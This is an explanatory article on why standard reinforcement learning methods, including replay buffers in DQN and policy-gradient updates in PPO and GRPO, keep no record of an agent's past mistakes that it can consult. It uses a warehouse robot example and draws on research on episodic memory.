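# Why standard reinforcement learning does not learn from the history of its own mistakes, and what episodic memory would add

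## How reinforcement learning agents learn, and what learning from past mistakes would require

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores, without being shown the right answer. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Atari games, Go and poker. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) traces many of the core ideas to work on animal learning and the brain.

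An agent that learns by trial and error can change its behaviour after a mistake without keeping a record of the mistake. If something later undoes the change, the agent has no record to help it avoid repeating it.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

In an invented example, a robot carries parcels across a warehouse to a packing station. At each moment the robot is in some state, which includes its position, speed, load and whatever else its sensors report. It takes an action, such as turning left, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. That step (state, action, reward, next state) is called a transition. A whole trip is an episode, and the ordered sequence of its transitions is a trajectory. The designers decide what earns reward. They might give points for each delivered parcel, deduct a little for every second, and deduct a lot for a wrecked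 robot.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions in each situation. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, call it the core of the agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, so a long training run produces a series of slightly different policies. A policy version is the policy after a given number of training updates.

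Rewards score single steps, whereas the agent should care about whole trips. The return is therefore the sum of the rewards from some point onward, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A value function estimates the agent's expected return from a given state. The most relevant version here is the Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s. An action can have a low immediate reward but a high value, such as a detour that takes extra seconds but may still lead to a safe delivery. A value is an average over everything that might follow, so if a route is quick on nearly every trip but disastrous on a few, its value combines both outcomes into one number.

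### Fitting values, or adjusting the policy directly

One way to learn is to improve the value estimates and then act on them, by choosing whichever action has the highest Q. The best-known method of this kind is Q-learning. After each transition the algorithm computes a target for the estimate Q(s, a), which the survey *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives as

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words: what the agent just got, plus the discounted value of the best thing it could do next, according to its own current estimates. The algorithm then moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the target.

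Suppose the robot's estimate for entering a certain aisle is 8. It enters, loses 1 point for the time taken, and arrives in a state where the best action has an estimate of 12. With γ = 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8. With a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 8 + 0.1 × (9.8 − 8) = 8.18. In a small problem, the program can keep the estimates in a table, and this update overwrites one cell. In a neural network, the update changes weights that are also used for other states, so the estimates for other aisles change a little too.

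The other way is to adjust the policy directly, rather than deriving it from values. The agent makes a batch of trips and compares how each action turned out with how well things usually go from that state. Actions that turned out better than expected become more likely, and actions that turned out worse become less likely, in proportion to the difference. This method is called a policy gradient, and the difference is called the action's advantage. Many such methods also fit a value function, but only to estimate the expected outcome. According to the survey, policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, which Q-learning with a neural network may fail to do. However, the estimated direction of improvement can vary widely from one batch to the next, which makes learning slow.

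Learning methods also differ in which policies' data they can use. On-policy learning uses only data from the current policy version, or one very close to it. Off-policy learning can also use data from other policies, and Sutton and Barto mention a human expert or a conventional controller as possible sources. The other policies that matter here are earlier versions of the agent's own policy. A trip that version 10 made is off-policy data for version 60, even though the same robot made it.

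Q-learning is off-policy. Its target uses the next action that current estimates rate best, regardless of what the robot did next, so an old transition stays usable. Most policy-gradient methods are on-policy, because they estimate how well the current policy's choices work out, and trips by an older version are evidence about a different policy. Exceptions listed in the survey include SARSA, which fits Q-values on-policy, and soft actor-critic, which trains a policy off-policy. In practice, most work uses either off-policy value learning with a replay buffer (a store of past transitions from which the algorithm draws training batches) or on-policy policy gradients.

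### The robot that goes back to the dock

Suppose that by version 10 the robot has found a short cut along the edge of the loading dock. The short cut saves time on almost every trip, but about once in 10,000 trips a wheel slips and the robot falls off the edge. After one such fall, training lowers the value of the short cut, or the probability of taking it, and version 20 takes the long aisle instead. Training continues on ordinary trips, where the only visible difference between the routes is time, and by version 60 the robot has drifted back to the short cut.

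(One mechanism that can produce such a drift is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when training on new data changes a network's shared weights.)

Most obviously, version 60 could have remembered the fall itself: where the robot was, what it was carrying, which way it turned, and that it went over the edge. An agent that can recall the event can compare it with its current situation.

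The fall also happened at a particular time, under a particular version of the policy. If version 35 learned to slow down near edges, a fall by version 10 is weaker evidence about how the robot drives today. The fall rate depends on the version too, since "once in 10,000 trips" describes one way of driving along the dock. If the record of a fall doesn't include the version, we can't tell which trips to count when calculating the rate.

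Finally, learning from past mistakes would require a record of the sequence of error, correction and result. Version 10 fell, training moved the robot to the long aisle, and the versions after that made, say, 100,000 trips without a fall, each taking twelve seconds longer. Somebody who knew this sequence would recognise that version 60's new route, which otherwise looks like a promising improvement in delivery times, reverses a correction that had worked. A dated list of falls would not be enough, because it leaves out what changed afterwards and whether the change helped.

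### Why the weights are not a record

Training does not store any of this in the weights in a form that anyone can look up. Each update adds a small positive or negative amount to every weight. Version 60's weights are therefore the starting weights plus the sum of all the changes since, and the individual changes cannot be recovered from that sum. The fall affected the weights, and its effect may persist, but that effect is not a record of the fall.

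An exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows how an agent can lose the record of its past returns without any change in its behaviour. The textbook describes a simple method that keeps a list of all the returns that followed each state-action pair and uses the average of the list as the pair's Q-value. The exercise is to make this more efficient by keeping only the mean and a count. The agent behaves exactly as before, but the individual returns are lost. Returns of 10, 10 and −20 leave a mean of 0 and a count of 3, as do three returns of 0, although only the first history contains a disaster. Even the full list does not record which policy produced each return, and the method averages them all "irrespective of what policy was in force when they were observed".

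There is a good reason to discard history like this. Reinforcement learning normally assumes, as Subramanian and colleagues explain, that the future is independent of the past given the present state (the Markov assumption). If the environment also stays fixed, a good enough summary of experience makes the original events redundant. The survey gives the example of an agent choosing between slot machines that each pay out with a fixed, unknown probability. The agent needs only the number of successes and failures for each machine, not the order of the plays. By the same reasoning, a robot that reliably retained "short cut: 1 fall, 9,999 safe trips" would not need to remember the day of the fall.

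Unlike a pair of counts, a network's weights can lose what old data established when they are trained on new data, and the basic algorithms don't mark any of it as worth protecting. The Markov assumption also applies to the warehouse, not the learner. The robot's state includes its position and load, but normally not the fact that this is version 60 and that an earlier version had to give up this route. Keeping a record is therefore useful mainly when the summary is lossy, or when the environment or the agent changes over time.

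### Episodic memory

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory from semantic memory. Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, quote his original definition, in which episodic memory "receives and stores information about temporally dated episodes or events", along with the relations in time and space among those events. An example is your memory of the afternoon you slid down a wet ramp. Semantic memory is organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules, such as knowing that wet ramps are slippery, and on Tulving's account it holds no record of how a person acquired that knowledge.

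In *Episodic Memory*, Tulving (2002) still describes episodic memory as concerning the "what", "where" and "when" of events, but says its essence lies in a self, a sense of subjective time, and a special awareness of re-experiencing one's own past. He thought the system was probably unique to humans. Engineers who speak of episodic memory in a machine use the 1972 definition and leave out the conscious experience. This extends the term, but not unreasonably, because Tulving discusses scrub jays, birds that hide food and come back for it, as an example of "episodic-like" memory. He also accepts that animals can learn from past experiences without being aware that they are doing so.

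For an agent, episodic memory is a store of particular past events that it can recall individually when a similar situation arises. Tulving's wording is a useful standard because it includes the dates of events and the relations among them. With a store of undated falls, the robot could recall what happened and where, but not when it happened or how the fall was linked to its correction.

Murphy, Vacaro and colleagues (2020), in *A Proposal for Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory*, list three abilities that such a memory needs: to store an accurate memory after a single exposure, to retrieve it from a partial cue, and to hold a large amount of experience. The first matters a great deal for a fall that happens once in 10,000 trips, because the robot cannot wait for a second example. They also warn that papers on deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) often use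 "episodic memory" to mean a saved copy of a network's internal activity, from which the agent cannot recover what happened in a specific past episode. That kind of memory may well improve performance, but it would not give version 60 a record of the fall.

Episodic memory differs from two other things that people call memory. The first is working memory, which operates within an episode. The robot uses it when it passes a blocked aisle on the way out and avoids that aisle on the way back a few minutes later. A recurrent network can do this because its hidden state summarises the observations so far. The second is the general knowledge in the weights, which lasts across trips but does not preserve their particulars. It resembles semantic memory in that respect, though Tulving did not make this comparison.

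Research on reinforcement learning can use terms for memory differently from psychology. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) calls memory "declarative" if it is used within a single episode and "procedural" if the agent carries it across several episodes or environments. Declarative memory is short-term if the remembered event is still within the stretch of recent steps that the agent can process at once, and long-term if it is not, so even "long-term memory" in this scheme ends with the trip. Recalling version 10's fall during a later trip would therefore count as procedural memory, whereas psychologists class the recall of an event as declarative and use "procedural" for skills such as riding a bicycle. Whatever the label, the robot needs a memory that survives both the end of the trip and the change of policy version.

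### A strong claim and a weak one

The complaint against standard reinforcement learning has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that these methods cannot learn from their past mistakes. Version 20 already casts doubt on this, since the robot fell and then stopped using the dock. Anyone who defends the strong form must therefore mean that an earlier version's mistake cannot keep later versions from repeating it. That is a claim about behaviour, and a standard agent would refute it by continuing to avoid the mistake through long further training, with no memory system added.

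The weak form of the claim is that, by default, these methods do not keep a record of the mistake that the agent can consult the next time it approaches the dock. Such a record would include the event, its date and policy version, and the correction with its result. One can largely check this claim by reading the algorithms, because it concerns what they store. It can be true even if the robot never falls again, or if an engineer has the whole story in a log file that the robot cannot access. A missing record could help to explain a relapse like version 60's, but it does not make one inevitable.

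## What a replay buffer keeps and discards

A replay buffer stores past events one by one, which makes it look like an exception to the weak claim. When the robot falls off the dock, the fall goes into the buffer as it happened. But the algorithm uses the buffer only to train the network. It samples events at random, regardless of when they happened, and in a long enough run it deletes every event.

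### The algorithm

The best-known algorithm with a replay buffer is the deep Q-network (DQN), which the company DeepMind built to play Atari games. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and it repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores the transition (state, action, reward, next state) in the buffer.
2. If the buffer is full, the new transition overwrites the oldest one.
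3. After every few actions, the algorithm draws a batch of stored transitions at random, with an equal chance for each.
4. For each transition in the batch, the algorithm computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) and changes the weights so that Q(s, a) moves towards it.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a flag to each stored transition to show whether the episode ended there. The transition includes no date or version number.

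### Why DQN shuffles its experience

Replay is older than DQN. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, trained simulated agents to find food and avoid enemies. He thought it wasteful to discard each experience after one use, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage the agent, are harmful to repeat. So replay was originally meant partly for events like the robot's fall.

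Lin's agents replayed each episode backwards rather than in shuffled order, and skipped any action that the current policy had become unlikely to choose. In the warehouse, the algorithm would therefore stop replaying the turn onto the dock once training had moved the robot to the long aisle and made that turn unlikely.

DQN draws transitions at random instead, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains why. Consecutive steps are very similar (a robot halfway down an aisle produces a long run of nearly identical transitions), so training on them in order is inefficient and makes the updates more variable. The current policy also determines the next training data, which creates a feedback loop. If moving left looks best, most of the data come from the left-hand side, and if the estimates then favor moving right, most come from the right. Mixing transitions from many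 earlier versions of the policy in each batch reduces these swings. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it also helps prevent the agent from getting stuck in one area of the game.

Q-learning is off-policy, so DQN can learn from a transition without knowing which version of the policy produced it. When the robot turns left at the corner of the dock, the reward and the next state depend on the floor, the load and the wheels, whichever version chose to turn. DQN computes the rest of the target from the network's recent estimates. An old transition therefore gives as good a one-step target as a new one, provided the environment has not changed. Lin states this condition and warns that old experiences may otherwise become irrelevant or even harmful.

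The version of the agent that collected the experience still matters indirectly, because it determines which situations end up in the buffer. This does no lasting harm when the agent stores its estimates in a table, as long as it keeps trying every action. With a neural network, Lin warns, repeated training on bad choices may also push the estimates for other situations too low.

DQN keeps one earlier version of its own network, called the target network. *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramani, 2019) describes it as a copy of the weights that DQN uses to compute max Q(s′, a′) and refreshes every 10,000 iterations. The copy stops the targets from shifting with every update. DQN never uses it to check whether the newer version has returned to an earlier behavior, and each refresh overwrites it.

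### What the update never receives

Random sampling separates each transition from the rest of its trip. The update for the fall does not include the 30 steps that led up to it. It also has no record of whether the fall happened an hour ago or last week, or which version of the agent was in control.

Some of this information can still be recovered from the buffer. New transitions overwrite the oldest ones in turn, so an engineer could work out the sequence of events from their positions. But the update does not use the positions, and the sequence disappears as the buffer overwrites it.

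The buffer does not keep the link between the fall and its correction, because the correction is a change in the weights and the buffer stores only steps in the warehouse. After the correction, the buffer receives many transitions from the long aisle, but none of them records that the robot is there because of a fall.

### Eight draws, then deletion

For Atari, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decorrelation* (2019) uses a common set-up with a buffer of 1 million transitions and batches of 32. The original DQN makes one update for every four actions. At that rate, the algorithm samples each transition eight times on average before discarding it.

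In a full buffer of N transitions, each one stays for N steps. In that time the algorithm makes N/4 updates, and each update draws 32 of the N transitions. The expected number of draws is

(N / 4) × (32 / N) = 8

The N cancels, so a larger buffer does not give the fall more influence in total. It spreads the same eight draws over a longer period. (Eight is an average. The draws roughly follow a Poisson distribution, so the algorithm misses about one transition in 3,000 altogether.)

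Suppose each of the robot's trips takes 100 steps, so a buffer of 1 million transitions holds the last 10,000 trips. The algorithm draws the fall about once every 31,250 updates, or once every 1,250 trips, so the robot may well make a thousand more trips before the fall affects the network's weights. After 10,000 trips, the buffer discards the fall. The 100,000 safe trips that followed the correction refill the buffer ten times, leaving almost nothing in it but the long aisle. If the network's estimate for the short cut then drifts upwards, the buffer has no example of the fall left to correct it.

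With a buffer ten times as large, the fall would stay for 100,000 trips, but the algorithm would draw it only once every 12,500 trips. Even a buffer that never deleted anything would have limited benefit, because the chance of drawing a given transition shrinks as the buffer grows. A transition stored at step t would be drawn about 8 × ln(T/t) times by step T, so a fall at step 1 million would be drawn about 18 times by step 10 million and 37 times by step 100 million.

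### How large the buffer should be, and how old its contents

*Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) reports the most thorough experiment on these quantities. It defines a transition's age as the number of updates since the agent produced it, and the replay ratio as the number of updates per environment step. The usual DQN settings give a replay ratio of 0.25, so the oldest transition in a buffer of 1 million is 250,000 updates old. The expected number of draws per transition is the batch size times the replay ratio, again 32 × 0.25 = 8.

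Enlarging a replay buffer normally makes its oldest contents older. Fedus and colleagues varied the buffer's size and the age of its oldest contents independently in Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN. They trained it three times on each of 14 Atari games, keeping the number of updates and the batch size fixed. The table gives the median percentage change in performance relative to the usual settings.

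| Buffer capacity | Oldest policy 25,000 updates old | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −31.9 | −70.0 | −78.1 | −74.9 |
| 316,000 | +12.4 | −57.4 | −73.9 | −76.6 |
| 1 million | +16.9 | 0 (usual settings) | −56.8 | −77.4 |
| 3.2 million | not run | +13.0 | −16.7 | −72.1 |
| 10 million | not run | +18.3 | +28.7 | −54.6 |

Scores generally improved with buffer size at a given age, and with fresher data at a given size. Part of the benefit of fresher data comes from more play, however. To fill a buffer of 1 million transitions with data at most 25,000 updates old, the agent has to collect ten times as much experience per update as usual. With batches of 32, the algorithm then draws each transition only 0.8 times on average, and under uniform sampling it would never use about 45% of them. The average score still benefits, because Atari supplies plenty of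 similar transitions, but the agent may never learn from an accident that happened only once.

Fresher data was better, with one exception. With the largest buffer, reducing the maximum age of the data from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates cut the improvement from 28.7% to 18.3%. Fedus and colleagues traced the drop to *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two games in which rewards are very rare. Agents that trained only on data from recent policies did not seem to find the reward. Similarly, recent versions of the robot no longer fall, so only old data can contain the fall. However, the experiment measured game scores, not whether agents went back to old mistakes.

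The effect of buffer size alone varies with the agent and the task. When Fedus and colleagues increased the capacity from 1 million to 10 million at a fixed replay ratio, Rainbow improved by 28.7% and plain DQN by 0.1%. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, had found that large buffers could harm learning. In their grid world, a neural-network agent learned nothing with a buffer of 100 transitions, learned fast with 10,000, and failed to find the best route with 100,000 or more. They attribute the harm to delay. If the algorithm samples one transition per step from a buffer of size m, the chance that it replays a new transition within k steps is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k, which shrinks as m grows. Their remedy was to add the latest transition to every batch. This helped agents with large buffers a great deal in the grid world, but not much in the Atari game Pong. In the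 warehouse, the agent would train on the fall immediately, but after that it would replay the fall only when it happened to sample it, as with any other transition.

Liu and Zou (2017), in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the replay memory had a best size even in a toy problem simple enough to solve with equations. With batches of 10, the agent learned fastest with a memory of around 250 transitions and more slowly with a smaller or larger one.

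### Variants that put some information back

Several variants of replay use information that DQN does not. The most popular, prioritized replay, draws a transition more often if the network's estimate for it is badly wrong. The chance of drawing transition i is proportional to pᵢ^α, where pᵢ is the size of the error and α sets how strongly the error affects that chance. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports that DQN with prioritized replay beat DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

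Suppose that the error on the fall is 100 times that on an ordinary transition and α is 0.6. The algorithm then draws the fall 100^0.6 ≈ 16 times as often, or about 127 times instead of 8 if the error stays that large. But it should not stay that large, because the purpose of the draws is to reduce it. The method also shrinks the updates for transitions that it draws unusually often, to avoid distorting the average. At full strength, this correction makes the 127 small updates add up to about eight ordinary ones. Prioritized replay therefore restores a sense of which events were surprising, and mainly changes how soon the network learns from them. It does not restore their dates or their order. (Designers can also choose to oversample catastrophes without such a correction.)

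Another variant restores a little of the order within an episode. An n-step return replaces the single reward in the target with the next n rewards. For n = 3 the target becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ max Q(s₃, a′)

where s₃ is the state three steps later. If the robot falls on the third step, the penalty now appears directly in the target for the first.

The drawback is that it now matters which version of the policy chose the actions. A one-step target depends only on what the warehouse does after an action, but a three-step target also depends on the next two actions, which an old version chose. Version 10 may have driven fast after turning onto the dock, while version 35 would have slowed down. Most implementations ignore this difference, and although doing so has no theoretical justification, it seems to work. Fedus and colleagues added Rainbow's improvements to DQN one at a time, on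 20 games, and only n-step returns let DQN benefit from a larger buffer. Prioritized replay made no significant difference, which surprised them, since one might expect a larger memory to need better selection.

Backward replay restores the order of a whole episode. Ramani explains that in Q-learning, information about a reward spreads back one step at a time. If the fall came 30 steps after the turn onto the dock, its penalty has to pass through the estimates for all the steps between. In random order this takes many draws, because the penalty can reach each step only after it has reached the following one. Replaying the trip from its end, as Lin did, can carry some of the penalty all the way back in a single pass. It may still stop early, because the max in the target assumes that the robot will choose the best action from then on, such as turning round. Backward replay better links the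 fall to the steps that led to it on that trip, but it doesn't show what the robot did about the fall on later trips.

The closest thing to a record of the policy version is the stored probability that the old version assigned to the action it took. Dividing the current policy's probability for that action by the stored one gives the importance weight. If version 10 turned onto the dock with probability 0.8 and the current version would do so with probability 0.02, the weight is 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025. Policy-gradient methods can multiply these weights over a whole trajectory to make old data usable, but this creates other difficulties.

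An algorithm can also use the comparison as a filter. Remember and Forget Experience Replay (Novati and Koumoutsakos, 2019) skips updates from experiences that have become too unlikely under the current policy. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) applies a similar test in training language models, and admits old data only if the policy has not drifted too far since the data was collected. Older data failed the test more often, but some of the newest data also failed, so age alone was a poor guide to compatibility. Like Lin's rule, such a filter tends to remove a mistake once the agent has learned to avoid it. A more thorough correction makes the old action less likely, so the filter excludes it sooner.

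### When the buffer does record the date

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, built a buffer that stores much of what DQN leaves out. The agent is a language model or, in some tasks, a vision-language model. Each entry contains a complete episode in its original order, its reward, the probabilities of its actions and the training step at which the model produced it. The algorithm can use that step to calculate how many updates have passed since the episode.

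It uses the age to reduce the episode's priority, which is

(size of the reward) × exp(−age / τ)

where τ sets how quickly old data fade. The argument for this formula starts from importance weights. As the current policy moves away from the one that produced the data, a few episodes get very large weights and most get weights near zero, so a large store of old episodes provides no more information than a small number of new ones. Ma and colleagues show that this effective number shrinks at least exponentially with the distance between the two policies (their KL divergence). They then assume, as a rule of thumb, that the distance grows in proportion to the number of updates.

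The discount made a large difference in the experiments, which used models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The figures below are peak scores for three of the seven main tasks.

| Task | No replay | Prioritized replay | Prioritized replay with age discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine (success rate) | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, easy version (score) | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
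| FrozenLake, navigation from images (success rate) | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |

Across all seven tasks, prioritized replay without the discount scored below no replay, and replay with the discount scored highest. The discount needs tuning, however. On the easy Sokoban task, τ = 500 gave the score in the table and τ = 1,500 failed completely. The scores are single peak values with no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences on the other tasks deserve less confidence. Still, the collapse of undiscounted replay on Sokoban suggests that old episodes can seriously harm a fast-changing policy when the algorithm treats them as current.

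The priority depends on the size of the reward, not its sign, so a disastrous episode starts with a high priority. With τ = 500, an episode whose penalty is 100 times the usual reward keeps its advantage over a new, ordinary episode for only 500 × ln 100 ≈ 2,300 updates. When the buffer is full, it deletes the episode with the lowest discounted priority.

Even here, the program uses an episode's date only to determine how soon to stop using the episode. The date could also show that a fall happened before a correction, and the program could then compare the fall with the trips after the correction, but the method doesn't include this comparison. The model being trained can't make it either, because it doesn't receive the date.

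### Is a replay buffer already an episodic memory?

In *Experience Replay Algorithms and the Function of Episodic Memory*, the philosopher Alexandria Boyle argues that DQN's buffer resembles human episodic memory in important ways, though she does not claim that it is episodic memory. She proposes that researchers could use it as an idealized model to study what episodic memory is for. An engineer can switch off replay and leave the rest of DQN alone, whereas it is hard to find a person who lacks episodic memory but is otherwise unaffected.

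The two systems resemble each other in what they store. Boyle considers Tulving's "what, where and when" a poor test of episodic memory, because people can remember an event vividly without knowing its date, and can know the date of the Battle of Hastings without remembering the battle. She considers episodic memory typically to be a detailed representation of a particular event that preserves its internal layout and sequence. DQN's transitions fit this description fairly well. Each state contains four successive screen images and the actions between them, and the transition adds the next action, its reward and what followed. If Boyle is right, the missing date does not disqualify the buffer, although the robot would still need the date to connect its fall with the correction.

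She also points out that DQN does much worse without replay, on some games by a factor of ten. The stored events help train a network that holds more general knowledge, and she takes this as tentative evidence that episodic memory helps people build semantic memory.

The main objection is that the agent never consults the buffer when it acts. At the corner of the dock, version 60 uses its weights to compute a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. If an engineer had deleted the buffer a second earlier, the robot would have turned the same way. The buffer has two of the three abilities that Murphy and colleagues require. It stores an event accurately after one exposure and holds a great many events, but it cannot retrieve one from a partial cue. Seeing the dock does not trigger retrieval of the fall. The algorithm draws the fall at random, quite possibly while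 the robot is at the other end of the warehouse.

Boyle accepts that DQN uses its stored experiences only for training, while people also recall events to decide what to do. For research on decisions, she instead recommends algorithms that look up similar past situations before acting as models. Her argument is therefore consistent with the weak claim. The buffer keeps a record of the fall for 10,000 trips, but the robot cannot look it up.

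## What a policy-gradient update keeps and discards

DQN's replay buffer keeps the record of the robot's fall for 10,000 trips. A policy-gradient method normally deletes that record after one round of training, leaving only a small change in the weights.

### The REINFORCE gradient

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After a trip, it changes the weights by a small step size η times

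Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t, Gₜ is the return from that step onward, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to raise a quantity fastest. So a positive return makes the action more likely in that state, and a negative return makes it less likely. The logarithm corrects for how often the policy takes an action. Since ∇log π equals ∇π / π, a rarely chosen action gets a larger update each time it occurs.

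The probability of a whole trip is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, such as whether a wheel slips. The responses don't depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows. This lets the agent learn without a model of the warehouse, but it also means the update contains no explanation of the fall.

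In practice, algorithms replace the return with the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of state s under the current policy. Without this subtraction, if a robot earned a positive return on every trip, the updates would raise the probability of every action it tried, by different amounts. Subtracting V(s) leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy.

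Suppose the policy computes its action probabilities from two adjustable scores, and at the corner of the dock it takes the short cut with probability 0.8 and the long aisle with probability 0.2. The robot takes the short cut and falls, which gives an advantage of −100. With η = 0.01, the short cut's score changes by 0.01 × (−100) × (1 − 0.8) = −0.2, and the aisle's score rises by 0.2. The probability of taking the short cut drops from 0.80 to about 0.73.

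### Collect, update, delete

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used policy-gradient methods, gets several updates out of each batch. It repeats a cycle:

1. The current policy makes a batch of trips, and the program stores each action with the probability the policy gave it.
2. The program computes an advantage for every action.
3. It goes through the batch several times, changing the weights a little each time.
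4. It deletes the batch, and the new version of the policy collects the next one.

During step 3 the policy moves away from the version that collected the data. PPO tracks this with a ratio ρ, the action's probability under the weights now divided by its probability at collection. For each action it maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, use a typical ε of 0.2. If the advantage is negative, the action stops contributing to the gradient once ρ drops below 0.8. The fall can therefore push the probability of the short cut from 0.8 down to about 0.64 in one cycle. A penalty of 10,000 would reach that limit sooner than a penalty of 100, but it would not push much further, unless a single step overshoots or the updates for other actions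 carry the probability along.

The program then deletes its record of the fall, and nobody can recover it from the weights. Suppose a batch contains 100 trips that all turned onto the dock from the same corner. If one trip has an advantage of −100 and the rest have 0, the average push is the same as if every trip had an advantage of −1. The robot would therefore end up with the same policy at that corner whether one trip was a disaster or all 100 were slightly slow.

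### Why old episodes cannot simply be kept

The algorithm could save old batches and keep training on them, but it would have to correct for the change in policy. To use version 10's trips to train version 60, it would multiply each trip's contribution by an importance weight, which is the trip's probability under version 60 divided by its probability under version 10. The environment's transition probabilities cancel, leaving a product of one ratio of action probabilities per step.

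A product of many ratios is rarely close to 1. If version 60 is 1.1 times as likely as version 10 to take each of 100 actions, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800. If each ratio is 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003. Language models have the same problem with longer products, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026). Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 per token gives a weight of about 21,000.

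Most trips mix high and low ratios, so a small drift is tolerable. Suppose version 10 chose between two actions with equal probability at each of the 100 steps, and a later version chooses them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The ratios are then 1.1 and 0.9. The usual measure of effective sample size divides the number of trips by the average squared weight, which makes 100 old trips worth about 37 new ones. If the later version's probabilities are instead 0.75 and 0.25, it takes about 5 billion old trips to match one new one.

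PPO uses each action's ratio on its own instead of the product. This ignores differences in how the two versions reach a state, which is a reasonable approximation only while the versions are nearly identical, so the denominator always comes from the version that collected the latest batch. When version 60 drifts back towards the dock, PPO compares it with version 59, and no term in the update refers to version 20, which avoided the dock.

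Some methods add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before this training began. That policy had not learned from any of the mistakes made in training, so the penalty pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Zhu and colleagues note that researchers often set the penalty close to zero or remove it for reasoning tasks.

Importance weights could help the robot if the program kept its record of the fall instead of deleting it. While the robot avoids the short cut, version 10's turn onto the dock has a weight of only 0.025, so the fall would have little effect on updates. If the probability of that turn later drifted up to 0.4, its weight would rise to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The fall would then affect updates more just as the robot was returning to the dock, unless the other 99 ratios outweighed the change.

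### What the agent learns from a failure

A negative advantage lowers the probability of the action in that state, and since probabilities add up to 1, the combined probability of the other actions must rise. How that increase is divided depends on the policy's current probabilities. Suppose the robot has a third route, a steep ramp that is also dangerous, and its probabilities are 0.80 for the short cut, 0.15 for the ramp and 0.05 for the long aisle. After the same fall and the same step as before, they become about 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. Most of the probability that the short cut loses goes to the ramp, because the ramp was already more probable than the aisle.

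Zhu and colleagues derive the same pattern for language models, where penalizing a token raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. They regard this as a strength, because a model trained on a great deal of text usually has sensible alternatives to the penalized token. A robot trained from scratch may not have sensible alternatives to a penalized action.

The update also does not locate the error. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) explains that in the usual form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO for language models, all the tokens of a response share one advantage. If a solution goes wrong at token 600, the update also penalizes the 599 sound tokens before it. Over many responses this tends to average out, since sound steps also appear in correct solutions. PPO can be more precise,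 because its value estimate can fall at the particular step where the solution got worse.

### When all eight attempts fail

GRPO has no value function. The model attempts the same problem several times, a checking program marks each answer right or wrong, and the algorithm compares the attempts with each other:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Researchers call this setting reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the advantage of a correct answer is √(wrong answers / correct answers). For groups of eight, this gives:

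| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the gradient, apart from any penalty for leaving the reference policy. The failures themselves do not change the weights, so the model has learned nothing from them when the problem comes up again.

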